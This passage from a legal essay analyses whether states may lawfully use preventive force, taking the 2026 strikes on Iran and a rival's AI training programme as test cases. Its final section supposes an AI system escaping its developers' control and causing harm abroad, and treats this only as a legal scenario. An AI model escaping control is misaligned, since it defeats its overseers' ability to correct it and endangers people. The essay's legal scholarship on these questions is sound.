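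The attack of 28 February 2026 went much further. As the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan describes in *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (Center for International Policy, 2026), the United States and Israel struck two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to continue. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit military sites across the country. President Trump named regime change as a goal, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spoke of removing an "existential threat".

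Khachatryan considers the attack's illegality beyond dispute, because the Security Council had not authorised it and Iran was not attacking either country when it began. He adds that overthrowing a government is a separate wrong, since Article 2(4) protects every state's political independence. He openly criticises American policy, but his point about regime change does not depend on his politics. Even a state with a valid self-defence claim may use only the force it needs to stop the attack, and replacing a government normally goes well beyond that.

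Other Western governments avoided the legal question. France, Germany and the United Kingdom jointly called on Iran to negotiate, without saying whether the strikes were lawful. Australia's prime minister supported them as action to keep Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Khachatryan fears that such responses support the idea that a state may attack because, by its own assessment, another is developing a dangerous capability. He thinks that idea has "no limiting principle". A government could easily extend it from centrifuges to computing clusters.

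### Whether the law has moved

Governments have become less willing to condemn such attacks. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned an attack on one reactor. In 2026 close allies of the states that carried out a far larger operation would not call it unlawful, and one applauded it.

Part of the difference has causes other than governments' views of the law. The United States took part in the later attacks and can veto any resolution against itself, so the lack of another Resolution 487 proves little. Allies may also keep quiet because they depend on American protection. A government can welcome the result of an attack without accepting a legal right to carry out others like it. Australia's statement, as Khachatryan quotes it, gives an aim but no legal rule.

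In a 2005 judgment on Uganda's invasion of the Congo, however, the International Court of Justice said that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the limits it lays down, and that states can take such fears to the Security Council. The Court has not withdrawn that statement. A change in custom would also require states to widely share the claim to a new right, and they do not. In the public record, a few governments have claimed to act early against weapons of mass destruction, some others have tolerated it, and many have not accepted it.

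On the fairest reading, anticipatory self-defence now has wide support, the last-chance version has some, and preventive force remains unlawful without the Security Council's authorisation. If the law is loosening, it is doing so for nuclear weapons. Their destructive power is known, and both Iraq and Iran had promised by treaty not to build them, whereas the destructive power of State B's AI programme is not known and State B has made no such promise.

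### A rival's AI programme as an imminent attack

In their Lieber Institute analysis of self-defence from the American side, Corn and Jensen concluded that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to be an imminent armed attack on the United States. They also doubted that it could be a use of force at all, so training a model does not give rise to a right of self-defence even on the broad American view of what triggers that right.

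Their conclusion follows from the number of steps between a training run and an attack. State B has to finish the model, the model has to work as well as State A fears, and State B's government has to decide to use it against State A in a way that kills people or destroys things on a large scale. None of this has happened while the model is in training. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin finds that the Charter offers only limited regulation of preparations for war, including the development of military AI. He regards this as a serious gap and wants the law to address such preparations directly. But his complaint assumes that preparing for war is not yet a wrong to which another state may respond with force.

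A defender of preventive force can reply that this reasoning makes State A wait until it is too late to defend itself. Suppose Hendrycks and Khoja are right that superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence, and that State B could disable State A's missiles and command systems within hours of deciding to. By the time an attack was imminent in Webster's sense, State A would have no means of resisting it. Its last chance to act would come earlier, while the model was still training in a few large data centres that State A could reach. Once State B had finished the model and copied it to many sites, destroying a building would achieve little. Blum made the same argument about the reactor, except that his deadline was the reactor's start-up rather than the end of training. The argument also fits Bowett's concern about an attack that leaves its victim unable to resist.

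The argument is a serious one, because a right of self-defence is of little use if a state can never exercise it in time. But it establishes only when State A would have to act, not that State B intends to attack, and those who accept the last-chance test require evidence of intention as well as capacity. Wanting to lead the world in AI is not such evidence, since a government may want that for its economy, for prestige or for its own defence. Israel could quote Iraqi officials who had called for its destruction, which is much more than State A would usually have, and the Council still condemned the strike.

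Capacity is uncertain too. Nobody can calculate what it would take to build a model that defeats a nuclear deterrent, the way experts could calculate how much uranium a bomb needs. State A would have to destroy the data centre before anyone knew whether State B's model could do it. The feared outcome may also not be an armed attack. If State B used its lead to dominate world markets or to bargain from a stronger position, State A might lose a great deal without acquiring a right to use force.

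Both states could also make this argument. If State B's next training run would close State A's last window to act, State A's next run would do the same to State B. Each could then lawfully bomb the other's data centres on the same day, which is the race to strike first that worried the defenders of the literal reading.

State A's case would be far better if it had specific evidence of a plan to attack. Suppose it obtained a copy of orders in which State B's military command told its forces to use the new system, as soon as it was ready, to destroy State A's power grid and missile forces, and that State B refused to stop when State A confronted it. Destroying the cluster training the system might then satisfy the last-chance test, though probably not Webster's, and only if State A destroyed no more than it had to. The plan to attack would justify the strike, and the system's power would explain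 why State A could not wait.

### When there is no attacker

If the danger is that an AI system escapes its developers' control, self-defence is a poor justification for force, because it is a response to an armed attack, and a government that makes a terrible mistake is not attacking anyone. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion spread radioactive fallout across many borders, but it would have been strange to call it an armed attack by the Soviet Union. A neighbour that had foreseen the accident would have had no right to bomb the plant in self-defence.

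The size of the danger does not change this. Extinction by accident would be worse than most wars, but a government that fears it has a weaker claim of self-defence than one facing an ordinary invasion. A government that fears both that State B's engineers will lose control and that State B will attack should therefore keep its evidence for each danger separate. Evidence of one, such as carelessness among the engineers or a hostile speech by the president, does not prove the other.

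The position might change if a system that had escaped control were already causing deaths or destruction in State A, and State B could not shut it down. State A could compare this with attacks by an armed group from the territory of a state that is unwilling or unable to stop it. Some governments claim a right to use force in such cases, but other states and many lawyers dispute it, and applying it to a machine that nobody directs would extend it further. The argument would cover only harm that had begun or was about to begin, so State A could not use it against a system still in training.

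Force can be lawful in two ways even when there is no attacker. First, State B could consent, which would make the operation lawful towards it. A government that had lost control of a system on its own territory might welcome help destroying the data centre. Second, the Security Council could authorise force against a threat to the peace before any armed attack. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, so each could veto action against its own programme. The Council could realistically authorise force only against a state that no permanent member wished to protect.
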